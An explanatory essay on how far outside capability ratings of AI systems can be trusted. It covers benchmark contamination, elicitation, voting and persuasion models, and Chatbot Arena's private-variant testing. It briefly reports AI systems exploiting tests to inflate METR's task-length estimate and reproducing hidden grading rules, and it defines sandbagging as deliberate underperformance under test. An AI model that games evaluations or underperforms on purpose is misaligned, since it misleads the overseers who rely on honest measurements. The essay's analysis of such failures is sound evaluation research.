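# How Reliable Are Third-Party Capability Ratings of AI Systems When Assessors Hold Private Information?

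## What a capability rating is, and who knows what

AI developers publish their own test results when they release a system, but the people who buy, regulate or live with these systems have good reason to want a second opinion, and several kinds of outsider provide one. Members of the public compare two systems' answers and vote for the better one. Academics and companies write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and some firms combine many benchmark scores into one index. Specialist organisations and government institutes test systems directly, sometimes before release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom puts the number of organisations in this last group at a few dozen worldwide. At the end of September 2026, executives of six large AI companies signed a pledge to work with an independent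 auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and according to NPR no law yet requires such testing, so developers and assessors settle the terms between themselves.

A capability rating is any published outside judgement of what an AI system can do, whether a score, a rank, an index value or an assessor's finding. An assessor is any person or body other than the developer that judges the system, including a single voter or a government institute. A system's capability is what it can do with proper prompting, suitable tools and enough computing power. This can differ from what it tends to do. For example, a chatbot that declines to write malicious code may be able to write it.

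*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines a model as having a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The two philosophers use quotation marks because they take no view on whether a model can try at anything. On this definition, a capability is a fact about what a model would do under suitable conditions, whereas a test records what it did under one particular set of conditions.

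### Why a score is only evidence

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the gap between performance and ability with a man called Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he misjudges vases that he would get right in daylight, though his skill is the same. If he has memorised the labels of all the test vases, he gets everything right, but nobody has learned whether he can spot a forgery. In their language model example, someone instructs a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but that is no evidence that it can add.

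Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the same point in the terms of educational testing. The simplest theory of tests holds that

observed score = true score + random error,

where the error averages out to zero over many questions. Most AI benchmarks rely on this theory without stating it when they report the share of correct answers. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break its central assumption, because their scores also shift with the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. These shifts are systematic. A tester who uses one phrasing and one configuration throughout can add a thousand questions and the shift will still be there. When several assessors or several tests share such an error, it is a common error, and averaging their results does not remove it.

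Scores are often too low because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing power and tuning that an assessor uses to bring out a system's best performance. Much of it depends on the harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of harnesses, describes published scores as a mixture of what the model can do and what the harness lets it do.

 

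The size of the effect varies widely between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models with far more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, showed a similar gain, and HealthBench, a medical test, showed almost none. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as solved if any of its many submissions was right. Even so, on a set of hacking exercises, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving when the tokens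 ran out, so those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

A faulty test can also hold scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a popular benchmark of 500 programming problems. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden checks that require a function name not given in the problem. Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which would limit an honest solver to a score of roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

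The same audit also found the opposite error, this time from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had thought almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software to supply a detail missing from the problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix, or wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI has a stake in how people measure its products, but this evidence counts against its own model too.

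Researchers disagree about how much contamination distorts ratings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before the final stages of training) on 20 benchmarks, checking whether they could reproduce complete test questions and answers without being shown them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and it dropped from first place to last. It might have solved some of those items unaided, so its proper score probably lies between the two figures. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 released models and finds that contamination mostly raises their scores by similar amounts, with rare, detectable exceptions. ERNIE looks like one of those exceptions.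 If the broader finding holds, contamination matters less to a buyer who only wants the better of two systems than to a regulator checking whether a system has crossed a fixed threshold.

Even when no questions leak, developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checks for this by slightly altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered versions. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

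### Updating on a test result

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a test that a system either passes or fails, it reads

P(capable, given a pass) = P(pass, given capable) × P(capable) / P(pass).

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new system can break into a certain kind of computer network. Capable systems pass a test of this ability 80% of the time, and incapable ones pass 10% of the time, by luck or by a shortcut. Jo and Wilson describe a family of test models with two error rates: the probability that a capable system fails (a "slip", here 20%) and the probability that an incapable one passes (a "guess", here 10%). Out of 100 such systems, 24 of the 30 capable ones and 7 of the 70 incapable ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the regulator's belief that the system is capable to 24 out of 31, or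 77%, and a fail lowers it to 6 out of 69, or 9%.

The next table changes one error rate at a time and keeps the starting belief at 30%.

| Test | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Contaminated | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Weak elicitation | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |

Contamination makes a pass nearly uninformative, and weak elicitation does the same to a fail. The result depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the general point that a score becomes a less precise public signal of quality as a benchmark becomes more contaminated or more saturated (most systems already score near the top).

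A second test helps only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two passes on sound tests with independent errors raise the regulator's belief from 30% to 96%. If the second test reuses the first one's questions and the same lucky shortcut works on both, the second pass adds no information, and the regulator's belief should stay at 77%.

### Four kinds of private information

The regulator in this example knew both error rates. In practice, the facts that determine them are often private information, meaning information relevant to a system's capability that one party holds and others cannot see. Each party also has its own signal, a noisy observation of the capability, such as the share of tasks the system solved in that party's laboratory. Information aggregation means combining many signals. It succeeds fully when the result is as accurate as it would be if all the signals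 were public.

Assessors keep test questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its makers release only sample questions that are not in live use. Such a held-out test keeps developers from training on the questions, but it also keeps outsiders from finding faults like those found in SWE-bench Verified. Hiding the marking rules from a model while it works is not enough either, since the model may be able to reproduce them. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four ranges that the hidden checks use. During ordinary work it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.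 An automatic judge did the counting, and a model could guess some rules from convention, so the difference between the two models is more informative than the count itself.

Assessors also see more than they have to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a system can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Reviewers then read the runs, found that some successes came from exploiting the test, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. METR published the correction, but readers would have had no way to know about it otherwise. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what such reports include or leave out.

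Developers share some facts with assessors in confidence. For example, OpenAI gives METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, access to reasoning traces, records of a model's intermediate reasoning during a test. Readers of the resulting reports see the assessors' conclusions but usually cannot check them against the full traces.

Only the developer knows what went into the training data, which variants of the system failed, and how they scored on internal tests. A company that trains six versions and releases one knows how the other five performed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats access to training data, source code and documentation as a separate level, beyond a full view of the model's internal workings. Baidu can check directly whether HumanEval was in ERNIE's training data, while outsiders had to infer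 it from the model's output.

### Three questions to ask of a rating

A rating's reliability depends on three things. The first is whether the assessors' signals contain the truth. If every assessor relies on a benchmark whose answers have leaked, no method of combining their results will recover the capability. The second is whether the published rating reflects those signals. METR's reviewers, for example, could have known about the exploits while the public figure stayed at 13 hours. The third is whether the rated party can change either the signals or what reaches the public. A rating can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the remedies differ, since a better test doesn't help when the results go unpublished.

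A developer, or the system itself, can influence a rating through five channels:

- The developer can choose what the public sees, publishing some results and withholding others according to what they show, a practice known as selective disclosure.
- It can train the system towards the test, with similar material or with the questions themselves.
- It can pay or brief the assessor, and so affect what the assessor tests and reports.
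- It can choose the set-up, including the version of the system, the harness, the computing budget and the time allowed.
- The system can behave differently under test than in use, and when it underperforms deliberately, by its own doing or by its developer's design, the term is sandbagging.

A developer's influence on an assessor may make a rating more accurate. OpenAI also advises assessors on how to get the strongest performance out of its models, and an assessor who ignored good advice might publish a score that is too low. But a developer could also give advice that steers the assessor away from a weakness, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which kind of advice the assessor received.

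## A majority vote among privately informed assessors

A leaked benchmark or a weak harness can mislead any single assessor. One possible remedy is to ask many assessors and go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem gives conditions under which this helps. It assumes a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, where each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right tends to 1 if p is above 0.5 and to 0 if p is below 0.5 (*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, 2021).

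Suppose that a group of hospitals is deciding whether to buy a system that reads X-rays. Each hospital sends one assessor, who tries the system, gets a result that points the right way with probability 0.6, and votes on whether the group should buy. The economists whose models follow write about elections, shareholders and committees, so the hospitals are only an illustration. With an odd number N of assessors,

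P(majority right) = sum of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), for k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k assessors out of N. The table gives the result for three kinds of group.

| Assessors | One | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |
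| Each right 60% of the time, with a shared fault | 60% | 74% | 80% |

In the last row, each assessor is right 70% of the time in four cases out of five. In the fifth case, they have all used the same faulty set of X-rays, and each is right only 20% of the time. A single assessor is therefore right 60% of the time overall. But in the fifth case the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, so adding assessors can't raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80%. An index that averages benchmark scores with a common error has the same kind of limit.

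*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes the assumption of independence as quite unrealistic. It gives examples where the better candidate wins with probability p however many people vote, and attributes this to the quality of the voters' initial information rather than to a fault in the vote itself. But researchers have extended the theorem to some kinds of correlated information and to voters of unequal skill, as *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) recounts.

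### Voting as if one's own vote decides

Condorcet assumed that people vote sincerely, meaning for whatever their own information favours. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) traces the game-theoretic study of his theorem to Austen-Smith and Banks, who showed in 1996 that sincere voting is not always a Nash equilibrium, which means that a voter can sometimes gain by voting differently even when everyone else votes sincerely. Unlike schemes that reward honest reports, majority voting does not pay voters for accuracy, so their only reason to choose carefully is the effect on the outcome. Under majority rule, a vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are tied. A strategic voter therefore considers what is probably true if the others have tied, and votes accordingly.

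An assessor's vote changes the result only when the others tie, but taking this into account sometimes makes no difference to how they should vote. Suppose 11 assessors start with even odds that the system works, and ten of them vote according to their trials. If those ten tie, their five favourable and five unfavourable trials cancel out, so the eleventh assessor should go by their own trial.

The answer changes if the group buys only when all 11 assessors agree. An assessor's vote then affects the outcome only if the other ten all vote to buy. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the system works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so ten of them raise even odds to about 58 to 1. An assessor whose own trial was unfavourable still faces odds of about 38 to 1, so should vote to buy. If everyone reasons like this, the votes stop reflecting the trials. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) credits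 Feddersen and Pesendorfer with showing in 1998 that strategic voting can defeat information aggregation under some voting rules.

Results are better under majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections with Private Information*, extended the jury theorem to strategic voters who want different things. In the hospital example, one assessor might favour buying the system if it is more likely than not to work, and another only at 90% confidence. Others might favour or oppose buying it whatever the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that in equilibrium in a large electorate, almost all voters ignore their private signals, but the few who use them are enough to elect the candidate who would win if all the private information were public.

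The reason is easiest to see when the system either works or doesn't. Because the trials carry some information, buying gets more votes if the system works than if it doesn't. Suppose buying would lose either way. It would lose more narrowly if the system worked, so a tie would suggest that the system works, and strategic assessors would shift towards buying. If buying would win either way, a tie would suggest the opposite, and they would shift towards rejecting. Votes stop shifting only when buying wins if the system works and loses if it doesn't. This holds even when many assessors have decided in advance, as long as neither camp is a majority by itself.

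Voters need to know a lot about each other for this to work. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that elections generally fail to aggregate information when the distribution of preferences is uncertain. Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021), in *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, describe another failure, which Mandler identified in 2012, where the same signal supports opposite conclusions in different situations. A very high benchmark score could be such a signal for assessors who don't know how clean the test is, since it suggests skill if the test is clean and memorised answers if the test has leaked. This application to benchmarks is an interpretation.

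### Choosing how many people vote

*Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2020) adds an organiser who tries to influence the vote by choosing how many people to recruit, at some cost per voter. The voters all want policy a in one state of the world and policy b in the other. The organiser has information about the state and wants policy a in both states. Each recruited voter receives a private signal but does not learn how many others are voting.

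A developer who wants a sale whether or not its system works could play this part by choosing how many assessors to invite. If they vote strategically, the developer should invite few of them when the system works and many when it doesn't. This sounds backwards, because a large panel ought to be better at spotting a bad system. The explanation lies in what an invited assessor infers. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, a companion paper in which turnout varies for reasons outside the model, express the inference as a product:

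odds that the system works = prior odds × turnout ratio × signal ratio × decisiveness ratio.

Each ratio compares the case where the system works with the case where it doesn't. Suppose the assessors know that the developer invites 21 of them if the system works and 401 if it doesn't, and one assessor starts with even odds that the system works.

1. An invitation is about 19 times as likely if the system doesn't work, because there are more of them. The assessor's belief that it works falls from 50% to 5%.
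2. The assessor's own trial goes badly, and at 60% accuracy this lowers the belief to about 3%.
3. The assessor then considers the case in which their vote decides. Say that the others vote to buy 70% of the time if the system works and 60% if it doesn't. Twenty other assessors tie about once in 32 votes, but 400 others tie only about once in 88,000. A tie therefore points strongly to the small panel, and so to a working system. The belief rises to 99%.

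The assessor votes to buy, even though both the trial and the invitation point the other way. The vote shares in this example are invented and do not form an equilibrium. In the equilibria that Ekmekci and Lauermann construct, most voters act as if they were in the low-turnout state, while some with strong contrary signals vote the other way. If the developer invites more assessors when the system is bad, the group buys the system whether or not it works.

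How damaging this is depends on why turnout varies. If it differs between the two states by accident, the vote goes wrong in some equilibria and right in others. Letting people abstain doesn't remove the bad equilibria, according to the 2022 paper. When a biased organiser recruits the voters, Ekmekci and Lauermann find that information aggregation fails in every equilibrium as the cost of recruitment approaches zero.

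This depends on the assessors not knowing how many of them are voting. If the developer had to announce the panel's size before the vote, an assessor would learn nothing more about it from the fact that their vote was decisive.

### Telling each voter something different

An interested party can also influence what voters know without changing the electorate. Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) describes the basic version, in which a sender publicly commits to a rule for what message to send in each state of the world. The sender then observes the state and sends the message. The receiver, who knows the rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts.

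For example, a single buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system works, and will buy if that chance is at least 50%. The developer commits to a demonstration that a working system always passes and a useless one passes three times in seven. Out of 100 systems, the 30 working ones and 30 of the 70 useless ones pass. A pass therefore means a 50% chance that the system works, and the buyer buys 60% of the time instead of never. The developer can't do better, because the buyer's beliefs after the demonstration have to average to the original 30%.

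Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study how far a sender can sway a large electorate by sending them messages when voters already have private signals and different preferences. Public messages do not work, because the jury theorem still applies after everyone has heard the same thing. Private messages also fail if they are independent of each other given the state. But if the sender correlates the private messages, any outcome is possible in some equilibrium, including the wrong choice in both states.

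The method for producing the wrong choice uses 2n + 1 voters and sets ε = 1/n. With probability 1 − ε, the sender sends good messages, and everyone receives "a" if the system works and "b" if it doesn't. With probability ε, the sender sends bad messages, and each voter receives an uninformative "z" with probability 1 − ε² and the wrong letter with probability ε². The voters know this procedure, but not which kind of messages the sender has sent.

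With 201 assessors, n is 100 and the messages are bad 1% of the time. Starting from even odds and leaving the trial aside, an assessor who receives "a" has odds of about a million to one that the system works. But the assessor also considers the case in which their vote decides, which requires the other 200 to tie. Suppose that the others who receive "a" vote against buying, apart from the 10% who always want to buy. If the messages are good, the result is a landslide and a tie is almost impossible. If they are bad, nearly everyone has received "z" and has only the trials to go on, so the vote is much closer. If buying gets 40% of the vote when the messages are bad and the system doesn't work, a tie is more than 10^42 times as likely in that case as when the messages are good and the system works. This far outweighs the million-to-one odds.

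The assessor concludes that, if their vote matters, their "a" must be one of the rare wrong messages, and votes against buying. Everyone else with an "a" does the same, apart from those who always want to buy. The group therefore rejects a working system by a large majority, even though each assessor has good reason to believe that it works. This behaviour sustains itself because, when a landslide is expected, a tie is strong evidence of wrong messages. Assessors' beliefs must average out to their starting belief across all cases, but this offers little protection, because ties are so rare that beliefs in a tie can be almost anything.

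The persuader needs to know little about the voters. Heese and Lauermann show that the same set of messages works whatever the voters' starting belief, preferences and private signals, within the model's broad assumptions. It also works when the rule requires more than a simple majority, unless too many voters have already made up their minds. The persuader doesn't need to know the truth perfectly either. If voters have symmetric two-valued signals, it is enough to be as well informed as two voters who pool theirs.

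Persuasion also depends little on the sender's commitment to the announced rule. In one version of the model, the sender is bound by the rule only with some small probability, and is otherwise free to send any messages that the rule allows. Persuasion still works as long as that probability is above 1/n, or 1% for the group of 201. The rule almost always prescribes the messages that the sender would choose freely, so the sender has little reason to deviate.

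The formal results concern large electorates, but the method can also work in small ones. In one numerical example, a sender gets 11 voters to choose the same policy in both states with 93% probability. In another, 40% of 199 voters vote sincerely, without considering ties, and the sender still succeeds almost every time.

The main weakness of the result is that it holds for only some equilibria. Heese and Lauermann prove that, with the same messages, there is another equilibrium in which the vote produces the right outcome. They argue that the manipulated equilibrium is easier to reach, because voters only have to interpret their message as if it were a bad one, while the other requires detailed calculations about everyone else's preferences. An earlier version, Heese and Lauermann (2021), considers voters who repeatedly adjust to each other's strategies. From almost any starting point,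 two rounds of best responses bring a large electorate very close to the manipulated equilibrium. This is a good reason to take that equilibrium seriously, but only if voters respond to the possibility of a tie.

### What carries over to ratings

Most people who rate AI systems probably don't ask how they should vote if everyone else were exactly tied. Heese and Lauermann say their assumption that voters reason this way may fit some voters and not others, and point to evidence of strategic voting by shareholders. The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation would be a small expert panel with a formal vote, such as a board that decides whether a system has crossed a danger threshold. Many ratings don't involve a decisive vote. In a simple average, for example, each rating shifts the result by the same small amount whatever the other ratings are, so raters have no tie to consider.

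The persuader's trick backfires when assessors are sincere. In the group of 201, everyone receives the correct message 99% of the time, and sincere assessors would believe it. The messages would therefore help them recognise a working system, even though the same messages lead strategic voters to reject it.

Sincere voting also reverses the strategic model's advice on panel size. Sincere assessors who are right 60% of the time, and who infer nothing from being invited, approve a useless system 40% of the time if there is only one of them, 25% of the time in a majority vote of 11, and 2% of the time in a vote of 101. A developer with a bad system should therefore want a small panel, and one with a good system should want a large one. A regulator can't interpret a developer's choice of a small panel without some idea of how the assessors vote. Real developers could also pick assessors they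 expect to be lenient, which Ekmekci and Lauermann's model leaves out because its voters are all alike before they receive their signals.

Sincere assessors can still be persuaded. For example, 101 assessors might each start out 30% confident that a system works, vote to buy at 50%, and have no trials of their own. With one public demonstration, the developer can get the group to buy at most 60% of the time, the same as with a single buyer. Private demonstrations work better for the developer. When the system works, it shows every assessor a pass. When the system doesn't work, about 85% of the time it picks 51 assessors at random and shows only them a pass. Each assessor then sees a useless system pass only three times in seven, so a pass raises their confidence to 50%, which is enough to vote to buy. But the group buys about 89% of the time, because the developer never misleads more assessors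 than it needs for a majority. Assessors with trials of their own would probably be harder to persuade.

Private briefings therefore help the developer whether or not the assessors think about ties. Public messages achieve nothing when voters in a large electorate are strategic, and they achieve much less than private messages with the sincere voters in this example. For AI, this would be a reason to require a developer to tell all its assessors the same things. The requirement would help less if the developer could still choose which results to disclose to everyone.

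A developer doesn't have to know what an assessor has learned elsewhere either. Vurankaya and Topcu study a sender who repeatedly faces one receiver, who also consults a private source that the sender can't see. By watching only what the receiver does, the sender can learn to persuade almost as well as if it knew how that source works, and the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Their model has no vote, so it doesn't require reasoning about ties. It assumes that the private source behaves the same way throughout, so the result wouldn't cover an assessor who kept changing their private tests.

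Most of these models require everyone to vote, but many people who rate AI systems do so by choice. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) considers voters who can abstain. In the standard model, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome vanishes quickly as the population grows, so only people who lose nothing by voting still vote. If public ratings work in a similar way, they come mainly from people who enjoy rating or have some other reason to do it, and those people may use the systems differently from everyone else.

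The models also allow only two options, which suits a regulator's question about a danger threshold but not a score or a ranking. Barelli and colleagues show that when there are more possible states of the world than alternatives to vote on, a majority vote can be unable to pick the right answer even if everyone agrees in advance on how to vote. In one of their examples, voters in an election want a moderate candidate, but each voter's signal indicates only whether the candidate leans left or right.

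Something similar could happen with an AI system's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose each assessor sees the system make one error, either by being too confident or by not being confident enough. Anyone who collected all the assessors' reports could see that an even mix of the two errors suggests good calibration. But if assessors vote yes or no on whether the system is well calibrated, the share of yes votes can only rise or fall steadily as the mix changes, so it can't be highest when the two errors are evenly mixed. This problem arises even if no one votes strategically, and publishing the reports themselves would solve it.

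Finally, in all these models people vote at the same time, while assessors of AI systems often publish one after another. This can lead to herding, where people follow earlier ratings and disregard their own information. Suppose the assessors who start with even odds, vote sincerely and are right 60% of the time can each see the earlier votes. If the first two agree, a third whose trial went the other way has two signals against one, and sensibly votes with them. The fourth assessor learns nothing new from that third vote and so follows as well, as does everyone after. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

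The herd is right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, because two correct signals in a row have probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and two wrong ones have probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A group of 101 does no better than a group of 11, and a reader who treated the 101 matching votes as independent judgements would be far too confident in them. If the same 101 assessors had voted before seeing anyone else's vote, the majority would have been right 98% of the time.

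## Chatbot Arena: ratings from public votes

On Chatbot Arena, the assessors are members of the public. A visitor to the website types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers from Berkeley and four other universities launched the site in 2023. The project has since become a company and changed its name, first to LMArena and then to Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe its leaderboard as the standard comparison of generative AI models and as highly influential in the press, the industry and academic research.

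Voters don't know which company's model wrote an answer, so they can't easily favour a brand. They also supply their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak.

### From votes to scores

Counting each model's wins would be unfair to a model that mostly faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for estimating strength from contests between pairs, which people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each model i gets a score R_i, and

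P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If one model leads another by 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, so it should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their battles. With a 50-point lead it should win 57%, and with a 10-point lead, 51%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

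The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that the battles are a fair sample, that chains of battles connect all the models, and that the mix of prompts stays the same. The last assumption is doubtful, because Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that stopped appearing in battles in 2023 was never tested on the later mix. In their simulation of four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models on the real leaderboard had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

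Scores also contain random error, whose typical size (the standard error) is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and counts one model as better than another only when their intervals don't overlap.

More votes don't remove an error that voters share, and Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help if most voters can't check the answers. Suppose one model answers hard physics questions correctly but plainly, while another gives wrong answers in an attractive layout. One voter in five can tell which is right and votes for it. If 60% of the others prefer the attractive answers, the correct model wins 52% of the battles and leads by 14 rating points. If 65% do, the correct model wins only 48% and trails by 14 points, and a million more votes would measure that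 gap more precisely without correcting it. These percentages are invented, but they show how a precise score can rank two systems in the wrong order.

The ratings also depend on voters' interests. Singh and colleagues note that the site's users are disproportionately developers, that prompts are limited to 12,000 characters, and that one released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. In November 2025, Arena added a leaderboard restricted to the most expert 5.5% of prompts. This helps if the people who write expert prompts can also judge the answers, which seems likely but is hard to check because the voters are anonymous.

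### An audit by a competitor

Singh and colleagues combined several data sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere and another was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, both of which have models on the leaderboard. The authors disclose that Cohere had submitted models, and say they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

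Their best-known finding concerns private testing. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and choose what to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers sampled about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models which developer had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for image understanding had another 16 from Meta.

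Asking a model who made it does not always give the right answer. Some models from Arena's own research said they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. But the researchers publish the code names and sample answers for the variants they attribute to Meta, so Meta could easily contest the list. Cohere's stake in the leaderboard is a better reason to question the paper's interpretation than to question its counts.

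Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It said large companies entered more variants because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before the study and did so to measure the effect. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. This suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made that option clear and that a smaller developer could reasonably have missed it.

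The study also found that a few companies receive much of the data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to that model, and so learns what Arena's voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, whereas the paper had put open-source models at 8.8%. Most of this difference comes from whether open-weight models are counted as open. The paper has a separate category for 41 fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Under either definition, two companies together received about 40% of the data.

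Some models also appear far more often than others. On one day, GPT-4.5 was in 34 of 100 sampled battles, while no Allen Institute model exceeded about 3% on any day. The paper compares each company's highest daily rate, which favours companies with many models, but this could hardly explain a tenfold gap. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. This is a sensible aim for a website, but the extra battles also give the leading developers more data.

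### How much the best of many variants gains

If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average exceed a typical variant's. Singh and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the measured scores vary at all. The gain grows with the number of variants and the spread of their scores. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 above.

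The spread has two sources. Variants may really differ in how often voters prefer them, and each measured score also contains random error. After 3,000 votes the random part has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the total spread is

total spread = √(real spread² + 6.3²).

The next table shows the average gain for different amounts of real spread. The last column shows the part due to lucky votes, which disappears as the released model receives new votes.

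| Real spread (standard deviation, in points) | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 27 | Part of the best-of-27 gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 18 | 24 | 7 |
| 20 | 32 | 42 | 4 |
| 30 | 47 | 61 | 3 |
| 65 | 100 | 130 | 1 |

The two sides hardly disagree about how much testing identical variants raises a score. For 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact calculation gives about 14. Arena is also right that new votes remove this gain. If Arena pools the votes from before and after release, 3,000 new votes halve the gain and 27,000 cut it to a tenth.

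The larger estimates are for variants that really differ. A summary in the paper claims a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, the estimate Arena criticized, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20 variants. The first estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among variants and the second about 27, so they can't both hold for the same spread. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a simulation can show how the gain depends on the spread but can't measure how much real variants differ.

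The researchers also ran a live experiment in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. If the published intervals are 95% confidence intervals, a gap of 17 points or more would arise by chance about one time in four, so Arena had good reason to call the difference ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the better of two scores, which in this case would gain about 6 points on average.

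A second pair, two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The real difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 70 points. If a typical pair of variants differed by 38 points, the real spread would be about 34 points, and choosing the best of 27 would add nearly 70 points to the score. One pair of variants from one company is very weak evidence that 38 points is typical.

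Arena has better evidence that it keeps private, the scores of the 27 Meta variants. Publishing those scores without names would show how much they vary, but Arena's reply gives a calculation instead.

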